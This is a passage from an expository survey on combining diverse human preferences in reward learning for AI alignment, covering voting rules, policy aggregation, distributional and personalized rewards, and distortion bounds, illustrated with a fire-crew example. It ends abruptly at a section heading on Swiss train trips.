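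The rule may also not need to handle every possible collection of rankings. If everyone shares a grounding with two values and ranks options by a weighted sum, a single number, the weight on procedure, determines each person's ranking. As this weight rises, the order of any two options can change only once. With an odd number of people, a majority vote on each pair therefore gives the median participant's ranking and meets all of Arrow's conditions. The fire crew's median weight is 0.7, so the vote gives the ranking P, M, R.

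With three values, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three people each care about only one value. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two people then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. For such cases, Zhong and colleagues use the von Neumann winner, which picks among the options with probabilities set so that no alternative beats its pick more than half the time on average. Here it picks each option with probability one third. For the fire crew, it always picks P, because P beats both alternatives by six to four.

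*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the learned reward to rank A above B if everyone does. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and some reward in the permitted class can produce it. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a wide range of other convex losses, can violate both requirements.

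A small example shows how their proof works. Options A, B and C have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Six people rank them A, B, C, and four rank them C, B, A. The best fit gives the features weights of 0.27 and 0. Now suppose we add a near-copy of each option. The copies of A and B are 0.01 lower in the first feature, and the copy of C has the features (−0.01, 0.005). If the six give the features weights of 1 and 3, and the four give them weights of −1 and 0, everyone prefers the copy of C to C, the six by 0.005 and the four by 0.01. But the fitted weights stay close to 0.27 and 0, so the learned reward is slightly lower for the copy than for C. The fit also violates majority consistency, because the six are a majority on every pair and a linear reward can produce their ranking.

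Fitting the reward to majority decisions instead of individual answers restores majority consistency. Pareto optimality still fails, and Ge and colleagues prove it must fail for every linear rule that depends only on which option wins each pairwise vote. Their own rule therefore considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it puts the option with the most pairwise wins first, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The resulting ranking satisfies both requirements and can be computed efficiently.

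In the fire example, however, this rule ranks the courses P, M, R, just as the pooled fit does, because majority consistency requires it. The rule prevents a learned reward from contradicting everybody, but it doesn't help the four who favour rescue. Someone who objects to pooling because minorities lose will need a different rule.

The protection for unanimous preferences is also fragile. If ten people each answer wrongly 10 per cent of the time, a preference they all share will look unanimous only 35 per cent of the time. Ge and colleagues present their results as theoretical and suggest estimating the majorities and unanimous preferences from samples. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that their analysis concerns ranking a fixed set of options, whereas a reward for trajectories must also score new ones. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*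 (2026) relaxes the linear model and examines what is lost by imposing the requirements.

### Voting on policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) proposes voting on policies instead of trajectories. They object to adding up people's rewards because doubling one person's rewards leaves that person's best policy unchanged but can change which policy is best for the group. Rankings of policies don't have this problem, but there are far too many policies to list.

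They solve this with geometry. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, and these frequencies are the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. For a single decision between the fire crew's three courses, it is a triangle whose corners are P, M and R and whose other points are random mixtures of them. A person's rank for a policy is the share of the solid's volume occupied by policies the person likes less. Multiplying that person's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change this share.

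The six like M better than 75 per cent of the triangle, and the four like it better than 62.5 per cent. The Borda count adds these shares over all ten people. M gets 7.0, more than any other policy, while P gets 6 and R gets 4. A Borda count over the three courses alone picked P. The results differ because the mixtures carry information about the gaps between scores. The six think M is nearly as good as P, so they prefer M to most of the mixtures.

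Another of their rules, max-quantile, selects the policy that maximises the lowest share. For the fire crew, this means following M at about 94 per cent of fires and R at the rest. Both groups then prefer the policy to two thirds of the triangle. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, for any number of people, some policy gives everyone a share of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The proof uses the solid's centre of gravity, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

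They tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can monitor only one of five warehouses at a time. The simulated participants cared about different warehouses and had rewards on very different scales. The researchers then rescaled each participant's result to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, and measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. With five participants who each cared about one warehouse, the index was 0.44 for the sum, 0.29 for the lexicographic minimum, and 0.02 for both Borda count and max-quantile. With ten participants who cared about random sets of warehouses, the values were 0.20, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.06, in the same order.

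The comparison favours the voting rules, because the sum and the minimum used the original scales while the evaluation used the rescaled results. A fairer test would have given the sum and the minimum the rescaled rewards as well. The shares of volume also depend on how an engineer describes the task. Listing P as two identical actions would change the shape of the solid, and therefore everyone's shares, without changing the crew's real options.

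### Who chooses the rule

The main objection to this approach is that choosing a welfare rule is itself a value judgement. An engineer who chooses the minimum over the sum is deciding how much the four people's losses count, though nobody chose the engineer to make that decision.

Zhong and colleagues' argument about pooling is a partial answer. Developers who avoid choosing a rule still end up using one, so they can't avoid the judgement, and it is better to make it where others can criticise it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to decide which people give feedback, what kind of feedback they give, and how to combine and use it. These questions arise under every method, including pooling. But making a choice openly doesn't automatically make it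 legitimate. Zhong and colleagues take as given the list of groups, their weights and which preferences are admissible, all of which are value judgements too.

Developers could ask people which compromises they find fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), participants recruited online picked the "best compromise" between groups. When the sum and the Nash product favoured the same option, people mostly chose it, and GPT-4 did so less often. These cases suggest that both rules capture part of what people mean by a compromise, but they can't show which rule people prefer.

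A vote on the rule may repeat the original conflict. If the ten people know which group they belong to, the six can vote for pairwise majority rule, which gives them P, and outvote the four, who would do better under the minimum. If people agree on a rule before they know what the disputes will be, it is harder for them to pick the rule that favors them, but those who expect to be in the majority still have a reason to prefer majority rule.

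## Many possible rewards instead of fixed groups

Clusters and welfare rules depend on a list of people or groups, and some researchers doubt that stable groups exist. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences shift with context, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Making the groups smaller doesn't solve the problem, because each group then supplies too few answers to learn from.

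The alternative is to keep a range of possible rewards without sorting people into clusters. Researchers have tried several versions, which differ in what the range describes and in whether the data must identify which answers came from the same person.

### A distribution of scores for each option

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that pooled rewards follow the Borda count, suggest giving each option a distribution of scores. They call this distributional preference learning. In one version, a neural network returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option, and the probability that a participant prefers A to B is

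p = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In the other version, called categorical, the network spreads probability over a fixed list of evenly spaced scores. Here p is the chance that a score drawn for A beats a score drawn for B, with ties counting half. Both versions look for the distributions that make the actual answers most probable, and neither needs to know who gave them.

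More data doesn't make these distributions collapse to a point, because their width represents disagreement and other hidden influences on the answers. For the fire crew, the ideal distribution for M is a single point at 0.6, while P has 60 per cent of its probability at 0.7 and 40 per cent at 0.1. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the width across all options by the explained variance:

r² = (variance of the options' mean scores) / (variance of the options' mean scores + average variance within an option)

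If everyone gives the same scores, r² is 1. The fire crew's true scores give an r² of only 0.05, because the three courses have similar averages but people disagree strongly about P and R.

The method treats the scores of A and B as independent draws, but the fire crew's scores for P and R are not independent. If they were, the crew's true distributions would imply that 36 per cent prefer P to R, but 60 per cent do. To fit the answers, the program has to learn distributions that differ from the true ones.

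In the chatbot data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness, the mixture was detectable because r² was lower for the combined comparisons than for either kind alone. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined. With the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A researcher can't use the same threshold for both versions, though, because 0.53 was the value for the combined comparisons in the first and for harmlessness alone in the second.

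### A hidden variable for each person

A distribution of scores shows that people disagree about P, but not what a particular person thinks of it. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adds a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers that represents whatever makes one person's reward differ from another's. The reward depends on the state and on z, and for a given z the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model.

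Two networks learn together. An encoder takes several comparisons by the same person and returns a normal distribution over z. The reward model then takes a z drawn from this distribution and predicts the person's answers. Training maximises

(expected log-probability of the person's answers) − KL(encoder's distribution, prior)

The prior is a starting distribution over z that is the same for everyone, and the second term penalises the encoder for moving away from it. The method needs several answers from each person, but no names or demographic details.

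The program also trains one policy that takes z as an additional input. A new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates z, and the policy acts on that estimate. For the fire crew, a reliable answer about P and M would be enough to tell the six from the four. Someone with moderate views could get a z in between, without the researcher adding another cluster. But the numbers in z don't have labels such as "procedure", as a cluster's weights do, so it is hard to check what they mean.

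Comparisons don't fix the scale of the rewards, so different values of z can produce rewards of very different sizes, which makes it hard to train a shared policy. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each state's reward with the average probability that the person prefers that state to others in the data. This average is in effect a Borda count for one person, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

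All the users in the experiments were simulated. In several robot tasks, different users wanted an object or the robot to end up in different places. Policies trained on pooled rewards aimed for one location or picked at random, while policies with the hidden variable mostly found the right one. When the program chose its questions to reveal as much as possible about z, it needed half as many questions to reach the same performance.

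They also tested reward models for language, with simulated users who judged answers by different criteria. The figures are for models based on GPT-2.

| Simulated users | Pooled reward | Distributional preference learning | Hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, judging by helpfulness or honesty | 49.8% correct | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four, each judging by a different attribute | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

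The other two methods scored low partly because Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which all users agreed. With two users, a model that ignores which user is choosing can then be right for only one of them on each pair. The hidden variable kept its advantage when a quarter of a new user's answers were reversed, but lost it when half were. There were also only a few types of user, and the comparison included no clustering method. The experiments therefore show that it helps to know which user is choosing, but not that a hidden variable works better than clusters.

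### A distribution over weights

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) infers a separate reward function from each of several experts' demonstrated trajectories. It divides each reward by the total score of a policy that imitates the expert, to bring the rewards to a similar scale. It then uses a person's comparisons of trajectories to decide how to combine the rewards.

It doesn't settle on one set of weights at once. It begins with a uniform distribution over the permitted weights and updates it after every answer by Bayes' rule:

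new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × probability of the answer given w

In the fire example, suppose the weights sum to one and the temperature is 0.1. The average weight on procedure starts at 0.5, and the crew follows M. If the first answer is that P is better than M, the average rises to 0.76 and the crew switches to P. The policy always trains on the average weights. For the next question, the program looks for a pair of trajectories where either answer would rule out a large part of the remaining distribution.

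This distribution describes uncertainty about one set of weights, so it does not preserve disagreement between people. Peschl and colleagues have a single person answer all the questions. If the fire crew's ten participants answered in equal numbers, the distribution would narrow with each round until nearly all of it lay around a weight of 0.53 on procedure, which none of them holds. The diversity in this method comes from the experts' demonstrations, and whoever answers the questions decides between the experts.

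In one simulation, an agent on a small grid could lead six lost people to safety or spend its time at a fire extinguisher. The simulated judge put saving people first. After 25 comparisons, the agent trained with MORAL saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 time steps at the extinguisher. An agent trained with the method of Christiano and colleagues, using 1,000 comparisons, saved 5.6 people but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. The test favored MORAL, which also had 50 demonstrations of rescues and a hand-written reward for using the extinguisher.

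In another simulation, one expert helped people and the other cleaned tiles, but both avoided breaking vases. The judge then always preferred the trajectory with more broken vases, but the agent still broke fewer as training went on. This happened because both learned rewards favoured keeping vases intact, and the weights used to combine them could not be negative, unlike in the pooled fit for the fire crew. This safeguard works only if every expert's reward leads to safe behaviour.

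### Sets of Pareto-optimal rewards

A researcher can also avoid choosing between rewards by keeping every reward that isn't clearly worse than another. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) starts with a pool of candidate rewards or policies and filters it by lexicase selection. The program puts the participants' answers in random order, keeps the candidates that do best on the first answer, then the best of these on the second, and so on. Repeating this with new random orders produces a set of rewards that are each Pareto-optimal relative to the pool.

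Suppose the pool for the fire crew contains rewards with weights of 0.8, 0.55 and 0.2 on procedure, and that all ten people judge every pair without error. If the first answer is that P is better than M, only the 0.8 reward remains. If the first answer is that R is better than M, only the 0.2 reward remains. The majority's reward is selected in 44 per cent of the random orders and the minority's in 32 per cent. In the other 24 per cent, the 0.55 reward is selected, even though it ranks M first and none of the ten people does. It remains because it matches the six-person majority's answer that M is better than R and the four-person minority's answer that M is better than P. The program treats each answer as a separate criterion, so it can select a reward that fits a combination of different people's answers.

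*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) estimates a continuous range of weights. The program fits weights to several subsets of the comparisons and includes every weight between the fitted ones. It then draws weights at random from this range, computes the best policy for each, and discards any policy that another one dominates. For the fire crew, the weight on procedure would range from 0.1 to 0.7, so the set of remaining policies would contain P, M and R.

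The method finds that range only if the subsets reflect different priorities. If every subset mixed the answers of the six and the four in the same proportions, the estimates would all be close together. In practice, someone must know which answers belong together, so the method still needs identities or groups.

Cherukuri and Lala state that, with d values, reaching an error of ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to d/ε², so halving the error would take four times as many. But the steps of their printed proof support only d/ε⁴, which means halving the error would take sixteen times as many. The number of policies to compute grows like 1/ε^(d−1). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes about 10 policies for two values and 10,000 for five.

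### Rewards that match the vote shares

A Pareto set doesn't record how many people support each reward. Halpern and colleagues add this information by giving each reward a weight, with the weights summing to one. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of options A and B, the rewards that score A higher have a combined weight equal to the share of people who prefer A. The calibration error is the average squared difference between this combined weight and this share.

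Two rewards are enough for the fire crew. One ranks the courses P, M, R and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them R, M, P and has a weight of 0.4.

| Pair | Share of people who prefer the first | Rewards that prefer the first | Their combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and M | 0.6 | P, M, R | 0.6 |
| M and R | 0.6 | P, M, R | 0.6 |
| P and R | 0.6 | P, M, R | 0.6 |

The error is zero. A single reward is counted as a vote for whichever option it scores higher, so it can only give a share of 0 or 1, and its error is at least 0.16 on each pair.

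The program needs several people's answers to each pair, but not their identities. The drawback is that different crowds can produce the same shares. Suppose 20 per cent of a crowd rank the courses P, M, R, 40 per cent rank them M, P, R, and 40 per cent rank them R, P, M. Every share in the table stays the same, but P is now the first choice of 20 per cent instead of 60 per cent. A researcher who assumes that everyone weighs the same two scores can rule out this crowd, because no weights put M last. Without that assumption, the researcher cannot tell from answers about pairs which crowd gave them. Halpern and colleagues aim for any set of rewards that matches the shares, and note that matching people's first choices would require asking for rankings or for the best of several options.

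They prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard in general, but that a small set can come close. A small random sample works here for much the same reason it does in an opinion poll. If we draw k people at random and give each person's reward a weight of 1/k, the expected squared error on any pair is at most 1/(4k). So some set of 25 rewards has a mean squared error of 0.01 or less, however large the population.

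A calibrated set could include a reward that most people find repugnant. Halpern and colleagues show that removing extreme outliers raises the error by only a limited amount. A reward counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with people at least twice as often as the least controversial reward. In the fire example, the majority's reward disagrees with a randomly chosen person on 40 per cent of the pairs and the minority's on 60 per cent, so the minority's reward stays.

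In practice, they add rewards one at a time. The first reward model learns to predict the vote shares, each later one learns from the errors that remain, and the program readjusts the weights after each addition. They tested this on four datasets of language-model answers, three with human judges and one with scores from other models. Two to four rewards were enough to get a lower error than the best possible single reward that always sides with the majority. The gains tapered off at around six rewards.

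That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because an ordinary pooled reward also predicts probabilities. The pooled fit for the fire crew predicts shares of 0.57, 0.57 and 0.63, with an average squared error of about 0.001, but a policy that maximises this reward always chooses P. The advantage of a calibrated set is that each of its rewards can guide a separate policy, which accurate predictions alone don't make possible.

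### Acting on a range of rewards

Someone has to turn a range of rewards into a decision before a fire crew can act, and each way of doing so has a drawback.

One cautious approach, used by Siththaranjan and colleagues, is to judge each option by the 0.01 quantile of its distribution, the score that 99 per cent of the distribution exceeds. With the fire crew's true scores, this gives 0.1 for P, 0.6 for M and 0.3 for R, so the crew follows M, as it would under the minimum rule.

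They tested the idea on the same harmful prompts as before, where the ordinary pooled model had ranked the harmful answer first in 25.1 per cent of cases. The distributional models did worse when judged by their average scores, at 30.5 per cent for the mean-and-variance version and 32.1 per cent for the categorical one. Using the low quantile instead reduced these rates to 20.3 and 13.4 per cent. It also lowered the first version's accuracy on helpfulness by 2 percentage points but did not lower the second's. The researchers scored existing answers and did not train a chatbot on the low-quantile rewards, so the test doesn't show how a trained policy would behave.

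The low quantile gives small groups a lot of power. If slightly more than 1 per cent of people strongly dislike an option, their scores determine its rating, even if everybody else loves it. Careless answers can have the same effect.

Personalization avoids the conflict by giving each user a different policy. This suits a driver choosing a route or a person asking a chatbot for advice, but each user has to answer questions first, and other people affected by the policy have no say. Personalization can also create echo chambers. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets small partly for this reason, and suggest letting users choose from a few policies. They also suggest that a chatbot could show several answers side by side or merge them into one, but a fire crew can't do either.

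The remaining option is to choose a reward at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. Halpern and colleagues recommend this for creative work, where variety is welcome. The fire crew would follow P at 60 per cent of fires and R at 40 per cent, so the minority would no longer lose every time. The crew would have to draw only once per fire, because if it drew again at every step it might begin a rescue and then abandon it. Even then, the expected score would be 0.54 for the six and 0.42 for the four. Both groups would be better off if the crew always followed M, which everyone scores at 0.6, but the crew would never choose M this way because it isn't the best option under either reward.

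## Whether comparisons show how strongly people feel

The case for M rests on how much each participant gains or loses, but a comparison records only which of two courses a participant thinks is better. Suppose the six who favour procedure scored M at 0.35 instead of 0.6, and the four who favour rescue scored it at 0.15. Everyone would still rank M second, so error-free answers would be the same, but M would now have the lowest sum of scores and R the highest.

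Learning a pooled reward or a calibrated set of rewards requires only the share of people who prefer each option. Computing the sum or the minimum of people's rewards requires knowing how strongly each person feels, on a scale that is comparable between people. If comparisons contain any information about this, it must come from people's errors.

### What errors reveal

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people make more errors when they care less. At a temperature of 1, each of the six who prefer P chooses it over M only 52 per cent of the time, while each of the four who prefer M chooses it over P 62 per cent of the time. Because the four feel more strongly about this pair, 53 per cent of all the answers favour M, even though fewer people prefer it.

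The table gives the Borda counts, whose order is also the order of the pooled reward.

| Answers | P | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.483 | 0.516 | 0.501 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.510 | 0.550 | 0.440 |
| No errors | 0.567 | 0.500 | 0.433 |
| *Average score, for comparison* | *0.46* | *0.60* | *0.54* |

At a temperature of 1, the pooled reward ranks the courses M, R, P, the same order as their average scores, because the logistic function is almost a straight line near zero. A small score difference d therefore gives a probability of about 1/2 + d/4, and the share of the crowd who prefer one course to another is about 1/2 plus a quarter of the average difference.

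The curve flattens as differences grow. A difference of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 and a difference of 6 gives 0.998, so doubling a strong preference hardly changes the answers. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as enlarging all the differences. P overtakes R below a temperature of about 0.24 and overtakes M below about 0.06.

Each noisy answer also carries little information. At a temperature of 1, 51.5 per cent of answers favour M over R, so it takes about 4,500 answers on that pair to put the share two standard errors above one half.

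### When some people answer more consistently

All of this assumes that everyone's errors follow the same law. Suppose the six answer at a temperature of 0.2, perhaps because they are more careful, while the four still answer at 1. Nobody's scores change, but the Borda counts become 0.559 for P, 0.545 for M and 0.396 for R, so the pooled reward is highest for P.

Learning a separate reward for each person doesn't remove the problem. A program that assumes a temperature of 1 for everybody will multiply the six people's scores by 5, because it can fit their consistent choices only by making the differences between scores larger. Comparisons also can't determine whether a constant has been added to all of a person's scores. The next table shows which course each welfare rule picks after scores are multiplied by a factor or shifted by a constant.

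| Rule | Original scores | The six's scores times 5 | The four's scores plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | M | P | M |
| Minimum | M | R | P |
| Nash product | M | M | P |

With the six's scores multiplied by 5, the minimum picks R, the course they like least, because they now seem well off whichever course is chosen. The minimum switches to R once the factor exceeds 2, and the sum switches to P once it exceeds 3.3. If the four are more consistent instead, multiplying their scores by just over 1.5 is enough for the sum to pick R.

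*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses the problem in the last column to argue for the sum. Under mild conditions, weighted sums are the only way of combining rewards that gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the answers, which rules out the minimum and the Nash product. But this result relies on a model that gives everyone the same noise, which fixes the scales. If temperatures can differ between people, the sum doesn't give a consistent ranking either. A defender of the minimum can also fix the constants by convention, for example by setting everyone's worst option to zero. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

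People's consistency seems to vary. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew which bar was closer and by how much, and some participants were more consistent than others. The fitted noise level combines attention, effort and eyesight. Repeating the same question only lets us estimate the product of a person's consistency and the size of that difference, not each separately. The task tested perception, so the results don't show how much consistency varies when people compare trajectories by their own values.

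### How much average welfare a method can lose

Even if everyone had the same noise level, the flattening of the logistic curve would hide some strong preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. They define a method's distortion as the largest possible value, over all populations, of

(highest average score that any permitted policy achieves) / (average score of the policy that the method chooses)

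when the number of answers grows without limit. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average score they could have had. The results rest on these assumptions:

- Every score lies between 0 and 1.
- Everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same β, which is one divided by the temperature.
- The people who answer are a random sample of the population.
- In the basic model, the program draws the two options in each pair independently from one fixed distribution.

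They analyse one situation at a time, such as a single prompt, and take the average score as the goal. The first two assumptions put everyone on a common scale, so the results do not account for the differences in consistency described above.

Gölz and colleagues compare the usual pooled reward with Nash learning from human feedback, a method that fits no rewards. It looks for the von Neumann winner among the permitted policies, the one that no other beats more than half the time. With L for the slope of the logistic function σ at zero, which is 1/4, and ℓ for its average slope between 0 and β, they show that for any options x and y

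(share who prefer x to y) − 1/2 ≤ β (L · average score of x − ℓ · average score of y)

Now let x be the Nash policy and y the policy with the highest average score. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero, and therefore

(highest average score) / (Nash policy's average score) ≤ L/ℓ = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

They prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this if each person answers one question. For the pooled reward, they apply the inequality twice, because Borda counts compare two options by how each does against all the others. The resulting upper limit on distortion is the square of the Nash bound.

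| β | Chance of choosing an option scored 1 over one scored 0 | Distortion of the Nash method | Upper limit for the pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The pooled reward's true distortion is always higher than the Nash figure, and for large β it is at least about twice as high. In the fire example, M's average score is 1.30 times P's. At β = 1, the theorem rules out P as the pooled choice because this ratio exceeds the limit of 1.17. With error-free answers there is no limit, and the pooled reward picks P.

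An example close to the worst case shows how the loss arises. Suppose β = 4.6 and there are many options. About 19 per cent of people score one special option at 1 and every other option at 0. The other 81 per cent score the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.1. When the special option is compared with another, the minority almost always chooses it and the majority rejects it 61 per cent of the time, so people's choices split evenly on every pair. A program that is given only one answer per person cannot identify the special option, even though that option's average score is 2.3 times as high as any other's.

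The usual limit on how far a language model may move from the original leaves the Nash bound unchanged, but under it the distortion of the pooled reward can grow exponentially with β. This is because the rewards may come mostly from comparisons with an option that the policy can hardly ever produce. The choice among the remaining options then depends on rewards fitted to other pairs. If the two options in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion of the pooled reward is unbounded.

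Typical losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one error-free comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The Nash method had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever of six overlapping groups fared worst. Their own method, which can serve different coffees to different groups, reduced this to 1.08. The theory gives no guarantee when comparisons are error-free, so both results are better than its bounds. But serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, which is better than the Nash method's result. The researchers treated each person's rescaled ratings as the true scores, which assumes that ratings are comparable between people.

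### What it helps to know about who answered

The example with the special option suggests that we can't tell from anonymous answers which option has the highest average score. Shirali and colleagues prove this for two or more options and two or more types of people, under any model in which the chance of choosing an option varies continuously with the score difference. More data doesn't help, because different populations can produce exactly the same shares of answers.

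One remedy is to assume more about the population. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, assume that people's deviations from the average scores are symmetric, so that a minority with strong feelings on one side has a counterpart on the other. The majority on each pair then always favours the option with the higher average score. Their method therefore looks for the reward function that agrees with the most answers, instead of minimising the cross-entropy loss. They tested it on 200 interview-based personas simulated by a language model. The learned ranking disagreed with the personas' average scores on about 8 per cent of pairs, compared with 12 to 13 per cent for a pooled fit. The fire crew violates the symmetry assumption, and with error-free answers this method would also pick P.

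Linking just two answers to the same person also helps. Let q be one person's chance of choosing A over B. If that person's errors are independent, the chance of choosing A twice is q², so across the population

(share who choose A twice) − (share who choose A)² = variance of q between people

Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct the shares for disagreement before fitting. A model trained on pairs of different questions can estimate the first term, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. The correction is only approximate, and it changes nothing in the example with the special option, because a pair that splits evenly stays tied whatever the variance.

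In that example, three answers per person would be enough to indicate that the special option's supporters feel more strongly than its opponents. About 23 per cent of people would choose it all three times, and 19 per cent would reject it all three times. The pooled reward and the Nash method don't use these patterns in each person's answers. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to both methods, however many answers each person gives.

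With answers from every type of person on every pair, the average can be learned exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model with equal noise,

(chance that all choose A) / (chance that all choose B) = exp(sum of everyone's score differences)

so the unanimous answers alone reveal the sum. For the fire crew at a temperature of 1, M's total score is 1.4 higher than P's, and unanimity for M is e^1.4, or about 4, times as likely as unanimity for P. But all ten agree only about once in 465 rounds. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable, given more than three types, for methods that train a policy directly on the comparisons without a reward model. Any such method that reliably finds the best policy has to ignore every pair on which people disagree. Learning each type's reward separately and averaging the results uses all the data, at the cost of training more models.

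One experiment tested the unanimous method on the language model Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The learned reward agreed with the average reward in 93.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 89.6 per cent for a pooled fit. For each pair, the experimenters kept drawing new answers until all three types agreed, so each label required several answers.

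### Ways to put people on one scale

Researchers can fit separate scores for each participant if they know who gave each answer, but a large difference between one participant's scores could reflect either a strong preference or careful answering. Researchers have several ways to deal with this ambiguity.

**Normalizing.** A program can rescale each person's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. This removes the effect of consistency, and for the fire crew, M then has the highest sum. But the result depends on which options are listed. If only P and R are available, each person gives 1 to one course and 0 to the other, so the sum becomes a majority vote and P wins 6 to 4. If we add a course that everyone scores at zero, such as leaving the building to burn, R wins 6.57 to 6.44. Requiring the weights on the values to sum to one, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, avoids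 this dependence but assumes that everyone has the same total concern to divide among the values.

Normalizing scores also can't recover how strongly people feel if their answers didn't include that information. Gölz and colleagues cite earlier work on error-free rankings showing that every voting rule's distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of options, even with normalized scores.

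**Graded answers.** If people reported their score differences exactly, one answer from each of the ten would replace the 4,500 needed above. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary least-squares regression on reported scores converges to the average score even when people differ. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes asking people for probabilities over the options, which a program merges without estimating rewards. The coffee survey collected grades from thousands of people, but both ideas still rely on everyone using the numbers in the same way.

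**Response times.** People tend to decide faster when one option is much better. In the experiment with rotated bars, the average time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gap between the options. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* calculates that a single response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, which is very little but still far more than the 0.0001 bits from a single choice. *ResponseRank* cites evidence that response times also correlate with differences in learned scores.

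*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds on a diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person accumulates evidence at a rate v, which depends on the score difference, and answers when the total reaches a threshold a or −a. With the noise in the evidence set to 1,

chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

Two people can both choose A 73 per cent of the time, one with a threshold of 1 and a rate of 0.5, the other with a threshold of 2 and a rate of 0.25. The second takes four times as long, so the program can use decision times to infer that this person is more cautious and has the weaker signal. A weak signal may still mean either that the person cares little or that they find the trajectories hard to read. People may also spend much of the measured time watching the trajectories.

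Collecting several answers from each person helps to find out what that person wants. But the answers determine only the person's scores divided by their temperature, so they don't help to compare how strongly different people feel.

### An experiment that could settle it

None of these remedies has been tested on trajectories against a known strength of preference. An experimenter could set that strength by telling each participant how much money they will earn from each of several trajectories, with more at stake for some participants than for others. Everyone would compare the same pairs several times and grade them, while the program recorded their response times. A rule would then use everyone's answers to pick one trajectory, and each participant would be paid the amount they had been told it would earn them.

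The researcher could then fit each participant's scores and check how many points equal one euro. If this number were nearly the same for everyone, plain comparisons would be enough to compute a sum. In the fire crew example, the sum would still give the right result only if the number for the group of four were at most 1.5 times the number for the group of six, and the number for the six at most 3.3 times the number for the four. If the numbers varied more, the researcher could apply each remedy to the same data and see which one most often picked the trajectory with the highest total earnings.

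Researchers may also be able to make people more alike before they answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which real people's answers moved towards a model of choice the researchers had selected. In one experiment, rewards learned from these answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from a control group's answers at almost every dataset size. A similar intervention could aim to make people equally consistent, and the payments would show whether it had worked.

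Payments would test whether errors follow the same law for everyone, but they can't show that a euro matters equally to a rich and a poor participant. People may also answer differently when lives are at stake instead of earnings. In a second round, participants could answer according to their own values and give up part of their pay to change the outcome, although how much they gave up would depend partly on how much money they have.

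## Whether people share meanings of values and fall into a few groups

Clustering people by their value systems avoids part of the problem of scale, because everyone's weights sum to one. But it assumes that people mean the same things by the values and that their priorities fall into a few groups. The trajectory experiments with clusters used simulated participants designed to meet both assumptions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also tested their method on real people, Swiss rail travellers choosing between single trips.

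### Train trips in Switzerland

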